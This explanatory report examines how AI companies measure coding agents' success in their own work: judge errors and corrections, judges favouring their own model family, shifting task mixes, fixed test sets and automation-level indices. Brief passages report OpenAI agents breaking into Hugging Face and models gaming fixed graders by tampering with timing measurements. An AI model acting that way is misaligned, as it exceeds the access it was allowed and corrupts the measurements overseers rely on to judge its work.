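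By the same formula, if the true success rate had stayed at 20% and sensitivity at 0.9, the judge would have had to go from passing 10% of failed sessions to passing more than 70% in six months to produce Anthropic's rise by itself. Anthropic would probably have noticed a change that large, so a drop in specificity is a poor explanation for a rise of 50 points, though it could well explain one of five or ten.

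### Correcting the rate with human labels

If people label a sample of the sessions, the company can estimate both kinds of error and solve the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for AI judges. Suppose experts check 200 sessions and find 100 successes and 100 failures. The judge had passed 90 of the successes and 30 of the failures, so its sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity is 0.7. The estimator then corrects an observed success rate of 60% to (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 50%.

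The sample has to be fairly large. With 200 labelled sessions, uncertainty about the judge's errors alone gives the corrected 50% a margin of error of about nine points either way. Cutting that to three points would take about 1,800 labels. The margin also grows quickly as J falls, and at J = 0 the judge passes failures at the same rate as successes, so no correction is possible.

The labelled sample also has to resemble the sessions it is used to correct. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, an AI classifier decided whether two review comments made similar points. The researchers measured a sensitivity of 0.87 and a specificity of 0.97 on 164 labelled pairs, then used those values to correct the results for 65,704 pairs. The full set included pairs of comments by two human reviewers, but the labelled sample had none. According to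 the study, the error rates plausibly carry over, but this had not been tested.

For a series that runs over many months, correcting with an old sample can be worse than not correcting at all. Suppose the company measured a specificity of 0.9 in March, and it has since fallen to 0.7. The true rate is 50%, and the judge reports 60%. Correcting with the March values gives (0.6 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.8 = 62.5%, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected 60%.

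Fiedler found a real case of this kind when comparing two small models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the knowledge test. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 for Gemma 3. Fiedler shows that correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates can lead to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model is better. A company that plots success by model therefore needs human labels for every model, at least until it has shown that the judge's errors are stable across models.

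Another correction relies less on the judge. The company takes the success rate that people found in a random sample, then adds the judge's rate on all sessions minus its rate on that sample. If people find 50% in the sample, and the judge finds 58% there and 60% overall, the estimate is 50 + (60 − 58) = 52%. A refined version, PPI++, weights the adjustment to reduce the margin of error. It performed better than Rogan–Gladen in Fiedler's simulations when the judge was poor, but it needs fresh labels for each model.

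### AI judges against human experts

AI judges agree closely with human graders when the criteria for success are written down. For *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a phone, human annotators and an AI judge graded the same 100 runs against explicit criteria. In 97% of runs, they agreed on whether the task had succeeded. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.94.

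*iOSWorld* (2026), another phone benchmark, reports 89% agreement and a kappa of 0.77 on 128 runs. On the same runs, a more lenient judge passed 188 criteria that people had failed, while the main judge passed 79 such criteria. If a company switched from the main judge to the lenient one halfway through a series of measurements, its success rate would jump.

Human labellers sometimes disagree too. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students labelled 931 runs, with two to four students on each run. Any two students labelling the same run agreed 88% of the time, even though they had video playback and a clear instruction to check against.

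Real work sessions are much harder to judge. Baumann and colleagues had two people independently rate the success of 90 coding sessions from 0 to 100. The two raters' agreement was 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Ten AI models scored between 0.43 and 0.60 against the ratings the two people later settled on. The best models were about as good as a second person, which is a low standard given how much the two people disagreed. Sessions in a company's open-ended tier are probably more like these than like phone tasks with a checklist.

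Judges can also be too harsh. Tang and colleagues had a model search sessions for cases where an agent went against a developer's wishes. It returned 29,896 cases, but a second check rejected 46% of them. In some of the rejected cases, the model had applied its own standard of good behaviour although the developer had shown no dissatisfaction. In others, it had blamed the agent without enough evidence in the log. For the remaining cases, the judge's labels matched experts' labels 82% of the time on average, but only 64% of the time on the severity of the damage.

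Most of these comparisons test whether the judge interprets the record as a person would, which is narrower than testing whether the work succeeded. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), for example, three experts labelled 100 agent runs using exactly the information the judge had. If a failure doesn't show in the log, the experts and the judge will both miss it, and their labels will still agree. To catch such failures, a company would have to ask the engineer who requested the work, preferably some weeks later.

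### Judges that favour their own family

Anthropic uses a Claude judge to grade Claude's work, and several studies have found that models favour other models from their own family. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four AI judges scored AI agents that handled customer complaints. Each judge gave its largest advantage to agents from its own model family. The effect was strongest for Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 and much smaller for GPT-5.

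A judge's preference for its own model family can be fair if that family does better work. *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for answer quality and still found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Two older Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. A rubric may not solve the problem, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work by Pombal and colleagues that found family preference even when judges used one.

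These studies cover dialogues and written answers, so the size of the effect on long coding sessions is unknown. A constant bias would raise Anthropic's success rates without creating an upward trend, but a trend could appear if newer Claude models wrote increasingly like the judge. Anthropic could check by having another company's model grade a sample of the same sessions, although this would expose its internal work to a competitor's model. The same doubt applies when Claude rates how much of Anthropic's research Claude itself leads.

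### Why companies use AI judges anyway

Scale is the main obstacle to having people label the sessions. If a person needed ten minutes per session, labelling the 400,000 sessions in Anthropic's study would take about 33 working years. Anthropic also warns that Claude Code sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth. Baumann and colleagues' result supports this, since their two raters often disagreed about the same sessions.

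Privacy is another reason to use a model, which can label confidential sessions while the researchers see only totals. A company can also apply the same model with the same instructions to every session, and relabel old sessions if it later changes the instructions. Human labels are harder to keep consistent because annotators get tired and leave, and their replacements may be stricter.

But applying the same rule to every session also repeats the same mistakes. If ten people label the data, their lenient and strict judgments partly cancel out, while a lenient AI judge raises every figure. Privacy makes that bias harder to discover because fewer people can look at the sessions behind a suspicious number. Automatic records can help without exposing the conversation. Anthropic used them to check its labels for types of work and found code changes in more than 90% of the sessions its model had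 labelled as creating or modifying code. These records confirm that the agent changed some code, which is much easier to establish than whether the change was any good.

An AI judge is still the only practical way to label this many sessions. It makes sense to have it label all of them and have people check a fresh random sample for each new model. Checking a few hundred labels per model would be cheap for a company the size of Anthropic or OpenAI.

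### Errors in the difficulty labels

Difficulty labels have no equivalent of a passing test. METR compared its judge's estimates of how long tasks would take a person with 34 human estimates. The judge's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the human ones, and mostly higher. But the human estimates were also guesses, and staff made most of them after the agent had finished the task. Such guesses can be badly wrong. METR (2026) notes in its May survey of AI use that participants in its early-2025 study overestimated AI's effect on their task times by 40 percentage points on average.

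An error of that size matters for OpenAI's time bands because each spans only a factor of two. A task that really takes an hour could easily be placed in the two-to-four-hour band. Suppose a quarter of the tasks in that band actually take less than two hours, and agents succeed on 80% of those and 35% of the rest. The band's success rate would be 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 35%, or about 46%, the same as OpenAI's October figure. Epoch AI, which also uses AI judges to estimate engineers' time, calls the estimates noisy and sorts them into broad groups for that reason.

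Anthropic's tiers don't depend on time estimates, but their meaning can shift as staff get used to AI and word their requests differently. A newer judge may also label different tasks as routine. If the problems that agents now solve easily move down a tier, the open-ended tier keeps only the hardest ones and its success rate understates progress. Anthropic could check for such shifts by having one judge relabel old and new sessions in random order with the dates removed. This would detect a change in the judge but not in how people write their requests.

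How a session went can also influence its difficulty label. Suppose agents solve 60 of 100 open-ended tasks, but 20 of those successes go so smoothly that the judge labels them "substantial" instead. The open-ended tier then shows 40 successes out of 80, or 50% rather than 60%. A judge that takes a large amount of finished code as a sign of difficulty would make the opposite mistake and move easy successes into the top tier.

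METR's judge assigns zero minutes to failed work because METR wanted to measure the time saved by successful work. If a company used those estimates to sort tasks into time bands, every failure would fall into the shortest band and the longer bands would show perfect success. Anthropic's January Economic Index report (2026) has a milder version of this problem. It finds that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer. That is plausible, but Claude judged success and estimated task length from the same transcripts, so a task may have looked longer because Claude struggled with it.

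One remedy is to show the judge only the opening request when it rates difficulty, but it then knows very little about the task. Anthropic tried something close to this in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), where Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated the length of 1,000 software tasks from the title and description of each ticket. In a separate check on Claude conversations, different wordings of the instructions gave similar estimates, with correlations of about 0.9. But the estimates for the tickets had a correlation of only 0.44 with the time developers actually spent, and the developers' own estimates, made with full knowledge of the codebase, reached only 0.50. Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones, which would push both towards the middle bands.

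## Did the models improve, or did the tasks change?

A company could label every session correctly and still not know why its success rate had risen, because staff change which tasks they give to an agent. If they hand over easier work than before, the success rate goes up even with the same model. The rate can also go down after the model improves, because staff may respond by giving it harder work. To tell these cases apart, the company has to look at the task mix, which is the proportion of each kind of task in the records of a given period.

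### What people hand over

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how the company's staff choose tasks for Claude. Anthropic surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August of that year.

The interviewees preferred to delegate work that was easy to check, self-contained or low-stakes, such as throwaway research code. They kept most design decisions and work that depended on taste or on knowing the organisation. One engineer said that Claude starts without the background to a team's code, and that supplying it can take more effort than doing the task. These habits keep many likely failures out of the records, so the success rate on delegated tasks is probably higher than it would be on all of the company's work. Similarly, METR's *Exploratory transcript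 analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) points out that transcripts leave out whatever people do without AI, so the time savings measured in them probably overstate the overall gain.

Other habits keep likely successes out of the records. One engineer rarely uses Claude for tasks that would take less than ten minutes, which are the ones agents tend to do best. Another is less inclined to use Claude the more exciting the task is. On average, respondents said that 44% of their Claude-assisted work was tasks they would not have enjoyed doing themselves. Tedious tasks can be trivial or very hard, so choosing tasks this way could raise or lower the success rate.

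People also delegate more as they gain confidence. One engineer compared using Claude to using Google Maps, which they first used only for unfamiliar routes and now use for their daily commute. Respondents estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier. The additional work presumably includes tasks they would have hesitated to delegate the year before, which would make the later mix harder.

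Users also learn what to ask a model and what to avoid. Respondents to Anthropic's staff survey put their average productivity gain at 50%, although METR's randomised trial had found that developers overestimate such gains. Anthropic suggests that good task choice may explain part of the difference between the two results, because METR's developers were held back by conditions, such as large codebases full of unwritten knowledge, that closely match the work Anthropic's staff keep for themselves. If so, a success rate can rise for months without a new model as people get better at choosing tasks. A company could test this by tracking one unchanged model's success rate from month to month, counting only the people who had used it from the start.

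### How the mix moves the rate

Suppose that an open-ended tier contains two kinds of task, and that a model succeeds on 80% of the easier ones and 20% of the harder ones. In January, a quarter of the tasks are of the easier kind:

0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 20% = 35%

By June, staff have learned which problems suit the model, and three quarters of the tasks are of the easier kind:

0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65%

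If a model succeeds on 80% of easier tasks and 20% of harder ones, a 50-point increase in the share of easier tasks raises its overall success rate by 30 percentage points with no change in the model. At those rates, the easier share would have to go from 10% to 93% to explain all of Anthropic's rise from 26% to 76% on open-ended tasks. A shift that large in six months is unlikely, but a smaller one could account for part of the rise.

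A change in the mix of tasks can also hide an improvement. In the next example, a newer model is better at both easy and hard tasks, but staff trust it more and give it mostly hard ones.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Success on easier tasks | 80% | 90% |
| Success on harder tasks | 20% | 40% |
| Share of easier tasks | 60% | 20% |
| Success rate in the records | 56% | 50% |
| Success rate with an equal mix | 50% | 65% |

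The records show a drop of six points, from 56% to 50%. If the company gives both kinds of task equal weight, the newer model leads by 15 points. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A manager who saw only the overall percentages might go back to the older, worse model.

### Evidence that the mix moves

The work Anthropic's staff gave Claude Code seems to have become harder during 2025. An automated analysis rated the complexity of each transcript from 1, for basic edits, to 5, for work that would take an expert weeks or months. The average rose from 3.2 in February to 3.8 in August. Tasks rated around 3.2 included fixing Python import errors, and tasks rated around 3.8 included building and tuning a caching system. Work on new features rose from 14% of transcripts to 37%, and design or planning rose from 1% to 10%. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the change in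 success rate over the same six months would understate how much Claude had improved.

But easy work was coming in too. Respondents estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened otherwise, including dashboards, documentation, tests, and fixes for small annoyances that nobody had found time for. These fixes made up 8.6% of Claude Code tasks. Much of this work is low-stakes and easy to check, so it probably raises the success rate. If the complexity ratings are right, the rise in their average suggests that the harder work outweighed the easy work.

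The tasks themselves may not have become more complex. The analysis rated whole transcripts, and Claude was doing more in each one. Its longest run of actions without human input rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2, while the number of human turns fell from 6.2 to 4.1. A transcript in which Claude does more can look like a more complex task even when the request is the same. Anthropic also warns that its sampling shows only each type of work's share of the total, so a larger share for building features could mean that staff built more features or that they used Claude less for other things.

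The survey has its own biases. About half of the respondents answered an open invitation on the company's chat tool, and the rest came from a group of 207 people whom Anthropic contacted directly, 31% of whom replied. Their answers were not anonymous, and Anthropic interviewed the first 53 people to respond. Enthusiasts are probably overrepresented. This matters less for studying the task mix than for studying productivity, because enthusiasts probably also produce a large part of the sessions.

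The mix of tasks can change even if no one's habits do, because teams use Claude Code for different things. In August 2025, building new features made up 55% of the pre-training team's use, understanding code made up 49% of the security team's, and debugging made up 52% of non-technical employees'. If security staff adopted Claude Code faster than everyone else, questions about existing code would make up a larger share of the company's records.

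A company's priorities also change. At OpenAI, the documented working time on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026. Growth picked up after July, when OpenAI was responding to a break-in by its own agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This must have changed what researchers asked agents to do, for reasons that had little to do with the agents' abilities. Since OpenAI's success rates range from 25% to 79% depending on the kind of work, such a change could noticeably affect the overall rate.

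### Time horizons from real use

Anthropic's usage data allow a direct comparison between tasks that people choose and tasks that an examiner sets. For its January 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic took two samples from one week in November 2025. One was a million conversations on Claude.ai, its chat service, and the other was a million exchanges from its API, the interface through which companies' software calls Claude. Claude labelled the samples for success and human working time. Anthropic then averaged these labels for each task in O\*NET, a US catalogue of what workers do in each occupation, and fitted a straight line of success against task length.

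| Source | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|
| Businesses' use through the API | 3.5 hours |
| Conversations on Claude.ai | About 19 hours |
| METR's tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 hours |
| METR's tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |

Anthropic collected the data just before it released Opus 4.5, so Sonnet 4.5 is the fairer comparison. Claude's horizon in chat was more than nine times as long as Sonnet 4.5's horizon on METR's tasks.

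Anthropic attributes the difference partly to chat users being able to break a long job into steps and correct Claude after each one, whereas METR's agents work alone. It attributes the rest to how tasks are selected. METR assigns the same tasks to every model, but customers choose their own based on how likely Claude is to succeed, how much effort the setup takes, and how much time they would save. API customers pick work they can automate, and chat users pick work that benefits from going back and forth. If people avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail, the success rate overstates how well Claude would do on the full range of tasks.

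The report concludes from this that a better model might show no improvement on the same chart, because customers could respond by bringing harder versions of the same catalogue task. For example, "Modify software to correct errors" covers both a missing bracket and a fault that a team has failed to fix for a week.

The 19-hour figure is also sensitive to small errors because it is extrapolated from a nearly flat line. The average Claude.ai task would take a person 3.1 hours, and 67% of conversations succeed. From there, success has to fall by only about one percentage point per additional hour to reach 50% at 19 hours. If the judge overstated success by five percentage points, the horizon would shrink to about 14 hours. The API figure is more reliable because the line crosses 50% within the data, with success falling from around 60% on tasks of less than an hour to about 45% on tasks of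 five hours or more.

Selection may also explain why, in the same report, Claude succeeds less often in countries where people write prompts that take more years of education to understand. Anthropic suggests that educated users may attempt harder tasks. Across US states, the relationship is reversed, and it is no longer significant after controlling for other features of the conversations.

### Reweighting the records

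The equal mix in the example above is a simple case of reweighting. For any number of kinds of task, the formula for the success rate is

rate = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … 

where w is the share of each kind of task and s is the success rate on it. To compare two models, the company uses each model's own s but the same w for both. Epidemiologists do the same when they compare death rates in a young country and an old one.

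The company can also divide a change in the rate into a part due to the mix and a part due to the model. For the mix, it multiplies the change in each share by the average of the two models' success rates. In the example, the share of easier tasks fell by 0.4 and the share of harder ones rose by 0.4, so the effect of the mix is

−0.4 × 85% + 0.4 × 30% = −22 points

For the model, it multiplies the change in each success rate by the average share:

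0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 20 = +16 points

Together these give the six-point drop in the records. A company that published all three numbers would show whether the models improved or the tasks changed, at least for the kinds of task it had labelled.

The result depends on which mix of tasks the company chooses. The newer model leads by 14 points with the older model's mix (70% against 56%) and by 18 with its own (50% against 32%). The choice hardly matters here because the newer model is better at both easier and harder tasks. If it had scored 90% on easier tasks and 15% on harder ones, it would lead by four points with the first mix and trail by two with the second. Publishing the rate for each kind of task is therefore safer, because readers can then apply their own weights.

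Reweighting makes small groups of sessions count for more, which adds noise. Suppose the company has 500 sessions, and only 50 are of the easier kind. The plain success rate has a margin of error of about four points. Giving those 50 sessions half of the total weight raises it to about six. If nobody asked the older model to do a certain kind of task, it has no success rate on that kind to reweight. Only 1% of Anthropic's transcripts from February 2025 involved design or planning, so a company with 1,000 sessions and the same mix would have had about ten such sessions.

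Adjusting for shifts between broad task categories changes the overall success rate less than one might expect. On Claude.ai, computing tasks fell from 40% of conversations in March 2025 to 34% in November. Claude succeeds on 61% of software development requests and 78% of requests about everyday life. Even if all six points had moved from software development to everyday life, the overall success rate would have risen by only one point. The changes that matter most are likely to be within a category, since the bugs counted under "debugging" can gradually get harder.

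Finer labels help, but reweighting the records can't account for work that engineers did themselves instead of delegating. One way around this is to run the older and newer models on the same requests, so that changes in what people delegate don't affect the comparison. Anthropic has tried something like this with single decisions from past sessions.

### Replaying old decisions

Anthropic collected Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers investigated open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it found a moment where the researcher took a detour that delayed the work before the session got back on track. It showed various Claude models only what had happened up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had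 suggested the better step.

On 129 such moments, Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. Mythos Preview reached 64% in April 2026. Every model was tested on the same moments, so a change in the task mix cannot explain the difference. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, though the 13-point gain, or about 17 moments, is only slightly larger than its margin of error. That margin would be about 12 points if the two scores were independent, and it is probably somewhat smaller because the moments were the same for both models.

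Anthropic deliberately chose moments where the researcher had gone wrong, so the 64% does not mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic says the test is not a like-for-like comparison. To check the judge, it ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move had been strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

These two results can be combined in the same way as those for the easier and harder tasks. If one decision in ten were a detour, a model that scored 64% on detours and 20% elsewhere would beat the researcher 24% of the time. To beat the researcher more than half the time, it would need more than two thirds of all decisions to be detours. How often researchers take detours is unknown, but two thirds would be unusually high.

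A weakness of both sets is that the judge compared the known result of the researcher's step with the imagined result of the model's suggestion, which nobody carried out. A suggestion that sounded sensible might also have led to a detour. This probably helps the models on the 129 moments where the researcher's step led to a detour and hurts them on the 127 where it worked.

The choice of sessions may also favour newer models. The researchers used the Claude models available in early 2026, which evidently had not prevented these detours. The selected moments may therefore be unusually hard for those models, which would make a later model look better in comparison. Anthropic could check this by adding detours from sessions in which staff used Mythos Preview.

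Replaying takes less work than repeating whole investigations, because each model has to produce only one suggestion. But research also depends on noticing that a direction is failing and abandoning it, which a test of single steps cannot measure.

### Fixed task sets

A company can test a longer stretch of work with a fixed task set, which it freezes at one date and gives to successive models. Anthropic gives every model it releases code that trains a small AI model. The model being tested has to speed this code up as much as it can, and the faster version must still pass a fixed set of checks for errors. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again.

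In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. It calls Claude superhuman at this part of research, but the comparison does not show what a person could achieve in a week or a month.

The size of the factor depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, and Anthropic says not to read it as a speedup of real training. How large the improvement looks also depends on the unit. A factor of three removes 67% of the running time, and a factor of 52 removes 98%. OpenAI uses the percentage for a similar test called NanoGPT, where the best human solution scores 72%, equivalent to a factor of 3.6. On that scale, Anthropic's results would rise from 67% to 98%, which is impressive but looks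 far less dramatic. The test still shows that Mythos Preview is much better than Opus 4 at the same task, since neither the code nor the checks had changed.

OpenAI builds fixed sets of test tasks from its own past work. The GPT-5.2 system card, a safety report released with the model, listed one test named after the company's code changes and another based on research problems. The table shows three sets from later system cards.

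| Test | What the tasks come from | Reported result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monorepo-Bench | Changes to a large internal codebase | GPT-5.5 slightly ahead of earlier models | Dropped as it neared saturation |
| OpenAI-Proof Q&A | 20 problems that each delayed a major project by a day or more | Best score 5.8% (GPT-5.3-Codex) | Dropped because some problems were unsolvable |
| Internal Research Debugging | 41 bugs in research experiments | 78% (GPT-6 Astra) | Still in use in September 2026 |

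Monorepo-Bench builds tasks from past code changes. For each task, OpenAI restores the codebase to its state before the change, gives the agent a human-written description of what to do, and grades the result with hidden tests, also written by people. This resembles SWE-bench, with the advantage that the code is not public.

OpenAI-Proof Q&A tests whether a model can diagnose a problem, not whether it can produce a finished change. The model gets the code and saved output of a run and has to explain what went wrong, for example why performance suddenly dropped. Each problem had taken a team at OpenAI more than a day to solve. The best score was 5.8%, which suggested that models were almost useless for this kind of work. But when OpenAI reviewed the set for the release of GPT-5.6, it found that some of the problems could not be solved under the test conditions, so the low score was partly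 due to the test.

The system card that reported the 5.8% also reported a median score of 50.5% for GPT-5.5 on the debugging set. Both sets come from real problems that had occupied OpenAI's researchers for hours or days. They differ in what the model is given and how strict the grading is, and someone had to choose the problems for each. A fixed set still involves selection, now by an examiner, but the selection is the same for every model, so it cannot produce a trend by itself.

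GPT-6 Astra's score of 78.05% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) corresponds to 32 of 41 bugs. With so few bugs, each is worth 2.4 points, and the margin of error is about 13 points either way. The rise from GPT-5.5 is still unlikely to be due to chance. But a high score does not always mean a finished repair. When OpenAI broke down GPT-5.5's results by task length, it counted any help that would have unblocked the researcher as a success, including a partial explanation. Even by this generous standard, GPT-5.5 became less reliable as tasks got longer.

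OpenAI uses these tests to decide whether a model has reached its "High" level for AI self-improvement, which it defines as equivalent to a capable mid-career research engineer. Astra's debugging score was below the level OpenAI treats as indicative of High. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, does meet the threshold, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

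### What freezing removes from a task

The crashing training jobs at Anthropic would be hard to turn into a fixed task. Claude found the cause by experimenting on live jobs, so Anthropic would have to rebuild a computing cluster and reproduce the crashes on it. Saving the logs and asking for the cause would be much cheaper, but the model could only read about the problem, not experiment. Some of OpenAI's bottlenecks may have become unsolvable in the same way, if the evidence the original team used was no longer available.

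The request changes too. Unlike the engineer in the live incident, the person who writes the frozen version knows the answer, because the grader needs one to check against. Knowing the solution makes it hard to describe the problem neutrally. The writer is likely to include the relevant files and leave out the false leads that took up most of the original team's time, in which case the task is, strictly speaking, no longer open-ended.

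Frozen tasks also usually give the agent no one to consult. In real sessions, the agent can ask what the engineer meant, and the engineer can mention that someone recently changed the network settings. In the Economic Index data, 67% of chat conversations succeeded, compared with 49% of single exchanges through the API. Anthropic thinks the opportunity to clarify and correct may be part of the reason, although the two groups of customers also bring different work.

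An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 shows how much freedom of method a test can allow while fixing the goal. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents a research problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the performance gap between the weak supervisor alone and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing.

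The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Anthropic also reports that the result did not transfer cleanly to its production-scale models. In ordinary research, the team would have gone back to work after finding this, but the score on a fixed task does not change.

A model can also exploit a fixed grader. OpenAI warns of invalid shortcuts in its test of writing fast low-level code, such as tampering with the measurement or moving the computation to a different processor. In another test, where an agent must improve a small model, an AI judge looks for cheating and gives a score of zero if it finds any. People at work can also be fooled, but they can notice that a result is suspiciously good and change how they check it.

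A task set also becomes outdated. One made from Anthropic's work in February 2025 would contain almost no design or planning, and none of the projects that became worthwhile only because Claude reduced the effort they required. The answers may also leak into training data. When engineers fix a bug, the solution enters the company's codebase, and a later model may be trained on that code. Keeping the task set private does not prevent this.

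When a test set is no longer useful, the company has to replace it in a way that keeps scores comparable over time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16 points higher than GPT-5.5 on a new suite of self-improvement tests, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6. The comparison is possible only because the older model was also scored on the new tests. Statistical offices use a similar method when they update the basket of goods behind a price index. They price the old and new baskets in the same period and use that period to link the two series.

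A company could do the same with its internal tasks. Each year, it would save a random sample of recent tasks and run both the current model and its predecessor on the old and new sets. If the newer model led by 20 points on last year's tasks but by only five on this year's, that would suggest it had improved mainly at the kind of work people used to delegate. The company would have to keep old models running and pay staff to prepare the tasks, including those with missing files or unclear requests. It should also include some tasks that engineers chose to do themselves, because agent logs don't contain them.

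## How much of a company's work does AI do?

An agent's success rate covers only the tasks that people delegate to it. Suppose a team has 1,000 tasks in a month and delegates 200 of them, and the agent completes 160. The success rate is 80%, but AI has done only 16% of the team's tasks. Another team also has 1,000 tasks but delegates 900, and the agent completes 540. The success rate is 60%, but AI has done 54% of that team's tasks.

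The company can calculate the 80% and the 60% from agent logs alone. To calculate the 16% and the 54%, it also has to count the tasks that nobody delegated, so it needs a list of the kinds of work its staff do. A list based on agent logs would leave out work that staff never delegate to AI, which would make AI's share look too large.

### Epoch AI's task list

In June 2026, Epoch AI published a first attempt at such a list for AI research. It took the idea from O\*NET, the US catalogue of occupations, which is too coarse for this purpose. The closest O\*NET match to a researcher at an AI company is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has 15 tasks. The first task, analysing problems and developing solutions involving computer hardware and software, covers almost everything an AI engineer does.

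Epoch AI drew up its own list of more than sixty tasks, in six phases, from a literature review and brainstorming. In the first phase, people decide what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. They then design experiments and systems, build the code and datasets, run the training and the finished models, analyse the results, and communicate findings and decisions. Each phase has subdivisions, and those of the "run" phase cover monitoring runs, keeping large computing clusters healthy, and keeping the service that customers use stable. The crashing training jobs at Anthropic would belong in this phase.

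Epoch AI split a task whenever it thought AI would plausibly automate the parts at very different times. It also more finely divided work that depends on taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people seem to disagree about such work.

Epoch AI then rated how much current AI automates each task, on a scale from 0 to 5. Anthropic later adopted the scale and calls the levels AL0 to AL5, for "automation level".

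| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing useful | Everything |
| AL1 (marginal) | Helps now and then with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text | The work, in the same way as before |
| AL2 (assists) | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of the work and review all of it |
| AL3 (collaborates) | Large chunks, under close direction | Make the decisions and put the pieces together |
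| AL4 (leads) | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct the course and approve the result |
| AL5 (autonomous) | The whole task, end to end | Little or nothing |

The levels describe who does the work, and a high level doesn't guarantee a good result. At AL4, people may still correct the AI's course. If an engineer redirects Claude once during a long investigation, the work can still count as AL4, even though the session fails under Anthropic's rule for success, which allows no corrections.

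Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and asks readers to report tasks it has missed or described wrongly. It also points out that the list is made up of tasks people do now, a limitation that no correction would fix. AI systems that have other ways of communicating with each other may never need to write a memo of key takeaways, so it wouldn't matter much if they were bad at it. They might also make progress by routes that look nothing like human research, which the list wouldn't cover at all.

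### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) applies Epoch AI's scale to the company's own research and engineering. Anthropic calls the result the R&D Automation Index and describes it as a prototype.

Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal documents, according to Mint. These records can include work that nobody gave to an agent, such as a design that two colleagues debated, so they cover parts of the company that Claude Code sessions don't. However, OpenAI reports that one of the main channels where its researchers ask other teams for technical help has become quieter, and as far as it knows, the questions haven't moved to another channel run by people. If this also happened at Anthropic, some support work would no longer appear in Slack because AI had taken it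 over.

The next step is to choose a sample, and how the company does this affects the result. If it picked Slack messages at random, a problem that took forty messages would be forty times as likely to come up as one that took a single message. A job that an agent finished overnight might have no messages, and so no chance of being picked. Picking whole projects would avoid this, but someone would have to decide where one project ends and the next begins. Mint does not say how Anthropic samples its records or how much weight each piece of work gets in the total.

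Anthropic's own models then do the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. AI judges make errors, and the records may also lack information the rater needs. An engineer who writes "fixed the crash" in a channel rarely adds who found the cause, which may determine whether the work is AL2 or AL4.

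In February 2026, Claude led less than 1% of the measured work (AL4). By August, the share was 26%. More than 90% of the work in August was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5, so Claude collaborated on at least 64% without leading it and did less than that on the remaining 10% or so. The 90% figure includes the work Claude led, but Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writes that Claude leads 26% and "also collaborates" on about 90%, which would total more than 100% if the two groups were separate.

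The zero at AL5 partly reflects a strict definition. Epoch AI allows "little or no" human involvement at AL5. In Mint's account of the index, an AI at that level has to identify a problem, decide how to address it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without a person. An agent that restarts failed jobs every night, with an engineer glancing at a summary in the morning, might reach AL5 by Epoch AI's wording but not by Anthropic's.

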